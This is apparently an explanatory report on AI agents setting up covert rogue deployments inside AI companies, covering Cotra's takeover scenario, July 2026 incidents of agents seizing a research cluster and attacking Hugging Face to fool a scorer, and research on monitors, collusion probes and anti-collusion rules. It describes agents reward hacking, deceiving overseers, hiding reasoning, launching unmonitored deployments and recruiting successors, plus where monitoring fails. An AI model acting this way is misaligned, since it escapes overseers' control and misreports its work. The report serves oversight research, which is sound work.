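Cotra made a forecast that is easier to check, that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. The forecast covers only whether agents could take this first step in the scenario. Some readers misread it as predicting a takeover within six months, and objected that no plausible mechanism for one would exist by then. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first step might already be possible, and that the forecast would hold "unless there's a dramatic improvement" in security. The six months end in late February 2027.

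### Gaining a foothold

METR examined this step in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. How long a small deployment lasted would therefore depend mostly on how soon someone looked for it. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

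The events of July made the first part of that assessment look more solid. Platformer, citing OpenAI's own account, reports that agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. At Hugging Face, agents built what the company called a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, and Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. Programs that restart themselves would help a hidden group of AI agents to persist, though they are not the same as such a group.

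Nobody has published evidence that the agents launched unauthorised agents of their own. Cotra thinks the agents active up to 13 July lacked the permissions to do this, and that if one had found an easy way, it would probably have posted it on the message board. The agents that gained control of the cluster may have been able to. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, though Patel doubts there was one. The outside investigators did not examine that period.

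Agents could want a hidden deployment even if they didn't want power. In July, each agent had a fixed budget, and the group had to find volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Extra agents with no assigned task could have run those experiments without that risk. A company can make hidden deployments harder by restricting who may launch agents and by accounting for all the computing capacity they use. The accounting would have to be precise, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym alone, and a hidden group of 100 would have been less than 1% of the total.

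### Staying hidden

Agents would next have to weaken whatever could expose them. To test how hard this would be, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The leading models of the time needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to beat the monitors. METR also found the models noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at software engineering.

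In July, at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, but they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. In a typical example of the worst attempts to deceive people, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that security staff quickly shut them down.

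Cotra suspects that this indifference to people was an accident of the agents' circumstances. The agents got their ideas about the scorer from the research paper on ExploitGym. If the paper had said that people read the transcripts, as METR's staff do in its tests, the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving people. They could already tell one another when to act and when to wait, so agreeing to keep quiet might not have been much harder. They might also have read the staff's internal messages to check whether anyone had noticed them.

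This is plausible but untested. A human investigator can change tactics, which makes deceiving one harder than fooling a fixed scorer. The obvious test would be to rerun the same prototype and tell it that people will check its work, but OpenAI has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", Fortune (2026) reports.

Overseers could stop agents at this point by reading their chains of thought and keeping logs where agents can't alter them. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable defence but had not applied it to its own research.

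### Recruiting newer models and influencing their training

A hidden group that never gained new members would fall behind as the company's models improved. Cotra notes that companies now finish new models every few weeks, and that rogue agents could send each one instructions for joining them.

In one partial precedent, the agents that took control on 19 July built on the work of earlier agents, most of which ran on a different model. The earlier agents had tried and failed to have their impossible tasks replaced with solvable versions. Cotra concludes from OpenAI's timeline that the later agents succeeded. The project therefore outlasted the agents that began it and passed to another model, though no one had planned the succession.

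However, the newcomers had a use for what they found. A model doing unrelated work would have less reason to join, and it might report the invitation. A more capable recruit might also take over the group and use it for its own aims. Salib thinks this danger would make an AI wary of building a successor. Erasing the first message board was not enough in July, but a company can reduce the risk of recruitment by giving each new model a clean environment, with no files or credentials from earlier agents.

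Agents with deeper access could try to make recruits more reliable by altering their training data. Experiments suggest that this is possible. When Zhou and Sehwag told models to covertly alter a successor, the models sometimes escaped detection. But nobody has reported agents doing this on their own initiative in a company's real training run, and the agents in July showed no sign of trying. They would have to know which data mattered, get their changes past any filters, and produce an effect that survived later training. If they succeeded, they would create a deliberate form of the misalignment cycle. Companies could make this much harder by keeping research agents away from training data and having people or an unrelated model check the finished model.

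### Gaining control as the company delegates

After spreading to newer models, the group would still need to turn its influence into control. In Cotra's scenario, the company would keep handing it work, so it would not have to seize much by force. Rogue activity could go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate projects. If staff asked AI analysts to investigate, compromised analysts might leave out the worst findings. Staff could easily blame the gaps on carelessness, since AI analysts already make plenty of mistakes.

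So far there is evidence that people have delegated work to AI systems, but not that control has passed to a hidden group of them. Even at Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of the AI research and development work in August, people still chose the overall direction and decided what to release. To keep that authority meaningful, a company would need staff who can check important results without help from the agents under suspicion. It would also need to be able to operate for a while with most of its agents switched off, because otherwise it may hesitate to stop them even when it has good reason to.

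Slowing down would give people more time to notice, but Cotra doubts that this would always help. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding a hidden group each month, the group has a 53% chance of surviving six months and a 28% chance of surviving a year, so delay helps the investigators a good deal. But if newer recruits make the group harder to find, and the chance of discovery falls by a quarter each month, those figures rise to 71% and 67%, so almost all the benefit comes from searching early.

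### How likely is the whole chain?

Cotra's scenario has five steps: gaining a foothold, weakening detection, recruiting newer models, influencing their training and gaining control through delegation. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of all five is about 59%. Even then, a defence that lowered the chance of a single step from 90% to 10% would reduce the chance of all five to about 7%.

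It would be a mistake to estimate each step separately and multiply the results, because the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each step has a 20% chance of succeeding at a careful company and a 90% chance at a careless one. The average for any step is 55%, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. The correct answer is the average of the two companies' totals:

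(0.2^5 + 0.9^5)/2 ≈ 30%.

Nearly all of that comes from the careless company. If agents succeed at the first step, gaining a foothold, that is also evidence that the company is careless. The chance that it is careless rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that the agents will also weaken its monitoring rises from 55% to 77%.

In practice, the steps could be linked through the agents as well as through the company. A model trained to be persistent and to help its peers might be more likely both to start a hidden group and to join one if invited. Some steps may also be unnecessary, since the group would not need to alter newer models' training if those models joined willingly. But if people notice a failed attempt, they might repair several weaknesses at once, which would make the next attempt harder.

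Nobody has measured these probabilities, and Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties they graded would combine, so the calculation can't show whether Cotra is right. But it shows that someone who doubts each step can still have reason to take the whole scenario seriously, if the doubts all rest on the same assumption about how careful companies are.

### Did the agents want power or only better scores?

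Most of the agents joined the Hugging Face attack to learn how to fool a scorer. METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, although agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic had also argued that models trained in its usual way were "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

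Cotra replies that the agents often gathered resources with no particular use in mind. For example, they worked hard to improve their internet access because it might help the group later. Models also commonly pursue high scores. Platformer reports that every model in a UK AI Security Institute study tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

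A strong enough wish for a high score could explain why agents would start a hidden deployment, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they would spend months recruiting and training other models. An agent that wants to pass a test this week gains nothing from a model the company will finish next spring. Cotra suggests that a group formed to help with cheating might gradually start working to preserve itself. This could happen without any agent planning it, because groups that recruit would last longer than those that don't. But no one has observed such a change, and it is the largest gap in the scenario.

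### Can people and rival systems still stop it?

People kept final control throughout the July incident. OpenAI shut down the agents it found, withdrew the prototype, paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its Astra model. This is strong evidence that the agents did not come close to lasting power, and it is consistent with METR's judgement that a determined company could still stop a rogue deployment.

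That control depends on discovery, however, and OpenAI was slow to discover the attack on Hugging Face. The alert that led the company to it came on 19 July, about eight days after the attack began. By then, many of the attackers had stopped running, for reasons nobody has explained. A group of agents that avoided attention could have gone undiscovered for longer. Cotra worries that the July attack may be the clearest warning people ever get, because later agents could do more damage inside a company without attacking an outside victim that would raise the alarm.

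Rival AI systems might raise the alarm, since they are less likely than copies of one model to join the same conspiracy. Patel hopes that open models could help keep the leading companies' systems in check. Cotra is sceptical because open models are less capable than the systems they would have to catch. A competitor's leading model would be closer in capability, but a company would have to let it read confidential records.

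Cotra suggests that the United States and China could jointly train an open model that both trust and use it to inspect each side's systems. People would have to assign any inspecting model to look for misconduct and give it a way to report what it finds, since none of the agents studied in July alerted a human unprompted.

### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control without any agent conspiring against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and so have less influence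 over what companies produce. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Each decision along the way could be legal and sensible. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to one that used AI to make decisions faster, and a government that resisted the change might fall behind its rivals. The effects would also reinforce one another, since companies that profited from AI could spend money to change laws and public opinion. People might grow richer for a time but still lose their influence over the economy's direction. In a worse case, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems could put the same resources to more profitable use.

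This process needs no rogue deployment and could involve perfectly obedient AI systems, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Its weak point, unlike that of Cotra's scenario, is that it requires AI to replace people across most of society. That would give voters and governments many chances to respond, for instance by sharing out the profits or reserving some decisions for people. Cotra's scenario could begin inside a single company, with most of the public unaware of it.

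The remedies also differ. Finding and removing a hidden group early could restore people's control of a company, but it would not help people who had lost influence through ordinary competition. Delegation to AI contributes to both processes. A company that relies on AI for most of its decisions has already given up some influence openly, and it would also find it harder to notice or switch off agents that were secretly taking more.

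## Why monitoring individual agents misses groups and lineages

A company can remove a hidden group of agents only if its staff notice the group. Most monitoring examines one agent's record at a time, and a group's misconduct may not be visible in any single record.

The insurer's two reviewing agents, for example, approve each other's code without reading it. Suppose reviewers across the company approve 88% of changes. In one week, the first agent reviews 100 changes, including 20 from its partner. It approves all 20 of those and 68 of the other 80, so its total of 88 matches the company average. The partner's record looks the same. An overseer has to compare who approved whose work to notice the pattern.

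Even that comparison is weak evidence at first. An honest reviewer with an 88% approval rate would pass 20 changes in a row about 8% of the time, and both members of an honest pair would do so about 0.6% of the time. If the insurer's 4,000 agents form 10,000 regular reviewing pairs, about 60 honest pairs will look equally suspicious each week. Searching for larger groups makes this worse because the number of possible groups rises so quickly, from 11 groups of two or more among four agents to over a million among 20. An overseer who searches them all will find some that look guilty by chance.

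Lineages pose a similar problem. Suppose the insurer lets each agent launch two helpers, and every agent does. Each agent's record shows that it kept to its limit, but starting from one agent, the tenth generation of helpers contains 1,024 agents. Trained successors can also drift gradually. If the developer accepts any new model whose approval rate for faulty code is at most one percentage point higher than the last one's, ten models in a row could raise the rate from 5% to 15% without failing a check. To catch this, the developer would have to compare each model with the first one as well as with its predecessor.

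In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents may gain abilities that no single member has and nobody approved. There is some experimental support for this worry. Rose and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Makins and colleagues, which found that spreading an attack across several agents hampers monitors that watch each instance separately.

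### What overseers can watch

| What overseers watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Plans that agents discuss openly | Hidden meanings, and coordination without messages |
| Written reasoning | Why an agent acted | Reasons the agent didn't write down, and plans of which each agent has only a part |
| Actions and outcomes | Harm, whatever the agents intended | Harm that appears later, and steps that do harm only in combination |
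| Internal activations | Signs of collusion that never appear in text | Models the overseer can't look inside, and collusion unlike the examples used to train the detector |
| Computing use | Instances that nobody authorised | Authorised agents that misuse their normal allowance |
| Ancestry | Which agents launched, copied or trained others | Copies outside the company's systems, and influence through shared notes |

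Messages and written reasoning are the easiest records to interpret, but they depend on what agents choose to write. If agents hid their meaning perfectly, the text of a message would be worthless as evidence. Records of computing use and ancestry don't depend on what agents write. For example, Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported agents launching deployments with monitoring switched off. An overseer could find these deployments by comparing a list of everything running with a list of everything monitored. But an overseer can learn little about purpose from these records, since a family of 1,024 agents may be a conspiracy or a large, legitimate job.

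Outcomes are the hardest to judge, because an overseer needs to know what an honest group would have achieved. *Colosseum* could calculate this for its simulated hospital, but an insurer has no such figure for its own software team.

Companies therefore use several kinds of monitoring together. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic review of coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring, among other layers. One layer can catch what another misses. But if every layer examines only one session or one change at a time, adding more layers won't reveal a group of agents working together.

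### When training discourages a model from writing about its shortcuts

Penalising a model for reasoning about misconduct can make its written reasoning, which is the most direct evidence of intent, less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which the training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

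If the number of reward hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would become 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would rise from 112 to about 459. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

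The finding matters for groups because all instances of a model share the same training. If that training taught the model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, thousands of records would omit them, and comparing one agent's reasoning with another's would not reveal them.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that the benchmark that showed it did not exist when the model was released. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at passing hidden information in Shirnin and Kudelya's tests. Overseers who plan to rely on a model's reasoning would benefit from measuring this ability first.

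### Looking for collusion inside the models

*Activations* are the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in those activations. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single models, and Rose and colleagues extended the idea to groups of models.

The researchers trained their probes on committees of four agents that discussed a choice and then voted. The 50 scenarios covered 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. They ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two agents told to steer the vote towards a worse option and hide that they were working together. The probe learned a direction that separated the colluders' activations from those of honest agents. An agent's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

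The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, both methods give 3, which suggests collusion. Now suppose all four agents score 3 because they are discussing a fraud case, a subject that resembles deception. The highest score is still 3, but the split is 0, which correctly suggests that no pair stands out. The split would also be 0 if all four were colluding, so neither method is reliable on its own.

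No method is known to be best in every case. If agents collude rarely but give a strong signal when they do, an overseer should look for the highest score over time. If they collude constantly and the signal is faint, adding the scores up works better.

Rose and colleagues report their results as *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen collusive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. For example, if two collusive runs score 8 and 4 and two honest runs score 5 and 1, the collusive run scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

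The probes were then tested on two kinds of scenario that were not in their training data. The first involved new types of task, such as sabotaging code reviews, manipulating a share price and slanting the news. In the second, two agents at a blackjack table used hidden signals to share information about the cards.

| Model | Familiar committees | New types of task | Hidden signals at blackjack |
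|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is the most impressive because reading the conversation helped little there. Strong Claude models given only the transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of that kind of signalling. When given examples from the probes' training data instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

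The figures for new types of task are less reassuring than they look, because each comes from the method that did best on that model, and an overseer would have to choose a method in advance. The method that scored 0.72 on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.48 on Qwen3-32B, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-OSS-20B also produced usable collusion in only three of the six types of task, because it refused or failed at the others.

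A monitoring method can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a busy company needs. On Llama-3.1-70B, the probes' best AUROC for new tasks was 0.93, but with false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught just 38% of collusive runs. In the blackjack games, by contrast, one method caught every collusive game at that limit.

The probes had most trouble with agents that nobody had told to collude. In an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, two agents judged each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, much like the insurer's two reviewers. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Written explanations were even less useful, since agents openly discussed colluding in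 only 2 of the 229 rounds. Some of these agents may have judged badly without colluding, so it isn't clear how much collusion there was to find. Still, probes trained on agents that follow orders to collude may not recognise agents that collude without being told to.

Detection also became harder as the group grew. With eight agents instead of four, the best AUROC on new types of task fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when two agents colluded, and to 0.74 when four did. The blackjack results stayed nearly perfect.

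A calculation shows why honest agents dilute the evidence. Suppose honest agents' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores average 0.5. If the overseer accepts false alarms on 1% of honest agents, the test catches only about 3% of individual colluders. But if the overseer averages the scores of 100 colluders, random variation largely cancels out and the test detects the group more than 99% of the time. Now hide the same 100 colluders among 10,000 agents and average everyone's scores. The chance of detection falls back to about 3%. Weak signals add up only if the overseer knows which agents to add together. (The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and copies of one model may well share some.)

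Probes also need access to every agent's internals. A developer has that access for its own models, but the insurer that rents one does not. If a rented agent colludes with an agent from another developer, perhaps nobody can examine both.

Finally, agents might behave differently if they know about the probes. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Das and colleagues in which the probes could still rank collusive runs above honest ones when the colluders knew they were being monitored. But the share of collusive runs the probes caught at a fixed threshold sometimes fell sharply.

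### Fifty human reviews a week

Even a good detector needs somebody to act on its warnings. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or about one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or one in 2,000. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went to further review.

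People can respond quickly when a warning reaches them. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though stopping the run took another two and a half hours. But records offer no protection if nobody examines them. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office cites the company's own account that an April 2026 incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the relevant evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

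An illustrative week shows how a group could go unnoticed at this scale. Suppose agents produce 75 million transcripts, of which 750 come from a colluding group. The monitor flags 90% of the colluders' transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives

- 0.9 × 750 = 675 true flags
- 0.001 × 74,999,250 ≈ 75,000 false flags.

By most standards this is an excellent monitor, but fewer than 1% of its roughly 75,700 flags are genuine. If people read 50 of them at random, the chance that they see at least one from the group is

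1 − (1 − 675/75,700)^50 ≈ 36%.

Over four such weeks the chance rises to about 83%. But one strange transcript looks like one misbehaving agent. Reviewers would need to see at least two to notice a pattern, and the chance of that in a given week is only about 7%.

AI systems filter and summarise the flags before Anthropic chooses its 50, which should help if they rank the serious cases near the top. This filtering helps less with a group whose members each did something minor, because each transcript would rank low on its own.

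Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 extra flags, clearing them at 50 reviews a week would take nearly two years. A company would assign more reviewers, but it might not do so fast enough.

### Linking flags to find a group

The colluders are easier to find if overseers group the flags before reading any. Suppose the agents' work is spread over 100,000 project folders, each of which appears in 750 of the week's transcripts, and the colluders share one folder. An ordinary folder has 0.75 false flags on average, while the colluders' folder has 675 flags, so sorting the folders by number of flags puts it at the top.

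Real false alarms would be less evenly spread. A legitimate computer security project might set off the monitor hundreds of times. If there were 99 such projects, reviewers who opened one transcript from each of 50 clusters each week would have a 50% chance of reaching the colluders in the first week. They would be certain to reach them by the end of the second if they kept track of the projects they had already cleared.

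Linking is most valuable when each agent's conduct looks almost innocent. Suppose the monitor flags only 2% of the colluders' transcripts, or 15 instead of 675. Fifty random reviews would then have about a 1% chance of including any of those 15. But 15 flags on one folder would still stand out once reviewers had set the security projects aside. If false alarms are independent, the chance that any ordinary folder gets ten or more is below one in 1,000. Linking also leads overseers to the other 735 transcripts, which the monitor missed.

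Ancestry records can link agents that share no folder. If a flagged agent got its working notes from an earlier one, an overseer can check every other agent that inherited the same notes. The records would also reveal the family of 1,024 helpers in which each agent kept to its limit, as well as growth that an evaluator would miss by counting only descendants of the same type.

The Hugging Face attack shows that linking agents is promising but difficult. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied all exchanged messages through a single package server. Grouping agents by that server alone would not have been enough, because other agents used it for its proper purpose. Linking the agent that wrote particular files to the agents that then read them would have been more useful. Overseers may not know in advance which kind of link matters, and each new kind they try will also link some agents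 by coincidence.

Overseers can reduce false alarms from coincidence by letting evidence build up over time. Suppose the two reviewers would always approve each other's work if they were colluding, but would do so 88% of the time if they were honest. Each approval is then 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as likely under collusion as under honesty. The overseer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.14 for each approval. A single rejection sets the score to zero, because this kind of colluder never rejects the other's work.

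After one week and 40 approvals, the total is about 166. After two weeks it is about 28,000, and after three it is over 4 million. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that an honest pair's total ever reaches some number K is at most 1/K. With 10,000 pairs to watch, the insurer could set K at one million and catch the colluders in the third week, with at most a 1% chance of ever accusing any honest pair.

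Rose and colleagues set out a general form of this method but have not yet tested it. Its guarantee depends on an accurate model of honest behaviour. If one agent writes excellent code, honest reviewers will approve its work more than 88% of the time, and the total will rise even though nobody is colluding. The insurer could allow for this by checking how often other reviewers approve the same agent's code.

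Linking agents' records requires someone to have all of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. An insurer can link the records of its own agents, but if one of those agents colludes with a repair company's agent, each company has only part of the evidence. When OpenAI's agents gathered on the German wiki, the outside researchers had the edit history but not the agents' reasoning.

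### When AI systems do the reviewing

People can't read 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, so AI systems have to review most of them. AI reviewers can also compare far more records than a person could, which is necessary for finding groups. But they may share the faults of the agents they review, and Pistillo and colleagues warn of shared blind spots and even collusion.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of misconduct. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and its mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 1%. Now suppose both are instances of one model, and 8% of misconduct is of a kind that every instance misses. Two reviewers would then miss just over 8%, and ten would do hardly better. A reviewer from a different developer would help more than another copy, to the extent that it misses different things.

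Within a lineage, a monitor can also inherit the flaw it is supposed to detect. If the developer's lenient old model helps train both the new coding model and the new monitor, the monitor may classify the coding model's leniency as acceptable and not report it.

Summaries can also hide links between agents. Before a person sees a flagged transcript, an AI system may have summarised it, and another may have summarised the summaries. If each of three such steps has a 70% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail reaches the human reader only about 34% of the time. Details that link agents, such as an odd file name or a request from another agent, are especially easy to lose because they seem unimportant within one transcript. Grouping the records before summarising them would preserve more of these links.

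The people who review the monitors' flags have been tested less than the monitors. Apollo Research has placed examples of misconduct in real transcripts to measure how many of them Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for human reviewers, and they report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review. They propose measuring how many planted examples get past both the monitors and the reviewers, much as US airport authorities project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

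To measure whether reviewers can find a group, testers could scatter traces of one joint project across 50 transcripts, each acceptable by itself, and see whether anyone connects them. Planting a single obvious flaw would not test this.

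## Rules and institutions proposed against both routes

If reviewers at the insurer found two agents approving each other's code unread, they would still have to decide how to respond. Competition authorities face the same decision when companies collude. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu and colleagues look for an AI equivalent of each of the authorities' main tools: sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance.

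### What a fine means to an agent

In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. Fines deter companies because companies want to keep their money and expect to still exist when the fine is due. The insurer's agents own nothing, and a run may end within hours. A fine on the insurer might persuade it to supervise its agents better, but the agents wouldn't behave differently until somebody changed their training or instructions.

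The closest equivalent is a penalty during training. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms and reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, approaching zero as the penalty grew. The researchers could see the prices they were penalising, but a penalty for suspicious messages might only teach agents to write less suspicious ones.

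Overseers can also take away an agent's tools, shared memory or contact with other agents, move it to low-stakes work or ban it. For agents already in use, these sanctions make more sense than fines because they limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals are. But they require the agent to have a stable identity. If the insurer bans one instance, it may start another a minute later with the same weights and behavior. Banning the whole model would stop 4,000 agents, most of which did nothing wrong. A developer could also change 1% of a banned model, rename it and give it a clean record.

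### Giving agents a reason and a way to report

MAN, one of the truck makers in the cartel, revealed it and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. This kind of leniency gives each member a reason to confess before the others do, and overseers could try to create the same incentive among AI agents.

Suppose two agents each gain 4 points from a pact if neither reports it. If either does, the first to report escapes punishment and the other loses 10. An agent that thinks its partner will report with probability q expects 4(1 − q) − 10q from staying silent. If it reports, it gets nothing when its partner stays silent and has an even chance of losing 10 when both report, so it expects −5q. Reporting is better when q is above 4/9, or about 44%. A 3-point bonus for the first report lowers that threshold to about 13%, so a little distrust could be enough to break the pact.

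This assumes that the agents decide independently. If they are copies with the same instructions, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Each gets 4 points if both keep quiet but loses 3.5 on average if both report, even with the bonus. Leniency could therefore fail to break up a pact between copies even where it would break up one between rivals.

Rewards for informers can also be abused. Agents might make false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing. In the example, if the two agents collect their 4 points each before one reports the other, they gain one point between them (4 + 4 + 3 − 10). Overseers could prevent this by confiscating the gains. They could also require reports to name files and times that can be checked against logs, because an agent's claims about another's intentions are hard to verify. Idowu and colleagues raise the more basic problem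 that an agent may have learned to collude without anything in it that amounts to knowing that it is colluding, in which case it could not confess.

They also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents, which have no stake in the main task and earn rewards only for finding hidden coordination. Such an agent would need a penalty for false alarms, because otherwise it would earn the most reward by reporting every agent.

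In the OpenAI incidents, some of the few agents that considered alerting a person saw no way to do it, and others complained on the agents' own message board. A usable channel for reporting to people would have to exist in every run, including tests with no user present. The agents' instructions would have to tell them about it, and somebody would have to read the reports. This needn't take much work. If each of the insurer's 4,000 agents made one mistaken report every 200 days, staff would have 20 of them a day to check.

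### Keeping agents apart and telling them apart

Auctioneers often prefer sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut the others before they notice and retaliate. The insurer could similarly make its reviewers' pact nearly useless by assigning each code change to a random reviewer and hiding who wrote it. With 200 reviewers, an agent's accomplice would see about one in 200 of the agent's changes, compared with 20 in 100 in the earlier example.

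Randomly assigning reviewers doesn't help if they are all lenient because they run on the same model, since they don't need to agree to be lenient. Using models from several developers would help more. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion among language-model agents fell as the number of agents and the variety of algorithms increased. But separating agents also hinders honest teamwork and can even block the channel for reporting misconduct.

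The insurer can separate its agents and still identify them by keeping a permanent identity for each one and showing the other agents only a temporary name. Changing these names stops agents from forming lasting partnerships, and the permanent identity lets overseers trace which agent did what so that they can impose sanctions. This is harder across company boundaries, where Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. The operator of a shared marketplace could require every agent to register, but nobody has the authority to require this on the open internet.

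Of the methods used against human cartels, monitoring carries over most easily to AI agents, because they leave fuller records than executives do, though detectors still miss a good deal. Auditors can also replay an episode with the agents' messages removed to see whether the coordination persists, which is impossible with a human cartel. They should choose some cases to audit at random, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

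The governance proposals mostly concern who oversees whom. For example, the team that trains agents to perform well should not also decide how much evidence of collusion triggers an alarm. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating AI overseers, as regulators rotate their staff to keep them from growing too close to the companies they supervise. Rotation would achieve little if every replacement ran on the same model. Idowu and colleagues also want people to be able to freeze a whole group of agents, which works only if someone learns of the problem in time.

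### Permission to create, and records of descent

If a person had to approve every helper that the insurer's agents launched, delegation would lose most of its value. A shared budget would be more practical. If an agent has 100 hours of running time and any hours it gives a helper come out of that total, then the agent, its helpers and any helpers they launch can't use more than 100 hours between them. A limit on the number of helpers per agent would still let the total number keep growing, because each new helper could launch its own.

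Permissions can work similarly, with each helper getting only permissions its parent has and losing them when the task ends. The rule also has to cover helpers with two parents. If one agent is allowed to write code and another to release it, a helper that inherits both permissions can write and release code by itself, which neither parent could do alone.

A person should approve each training run for a successor, because these runs happen less often and their effects last longer. The approval should cover the data and the graders as well as the run, or agents could use an approved run to give the successor an aim that nobody approved.

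An ancestry record for a launched agent lists its parent, weights, instructions and any inherited notes. A trained model has no single parent, so its record would have to name the models that wrote, filtered and graded its training data and those that evaluated it. A developer that later found a flaw in one model could then trace every successor it might have affected. The developer could also apply restrictions to the whole lineage, so that changing 1% of a model would no longer exempt it. The software that launches agents should write these records, since agents under suspicion could falsify their own. The records would not include copies running elsewhere.

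Limits on computing capacity could slow the creation of successors and help expose unauthorised ones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing capacity and have independent auditors check the figures. They would also cap at 15% the share used to make models more capable, which is 64% in their example disclosure. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year, which they think would probably not be enough.

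Such accounts would be too coarse to reveal a small hidden group. The same example lists 7% of capacity as idle, and a group using 0.3% could easily hide in that. To find such a group, auditors would need to match individual instances to approved jobs.

### The red line on copying without approval

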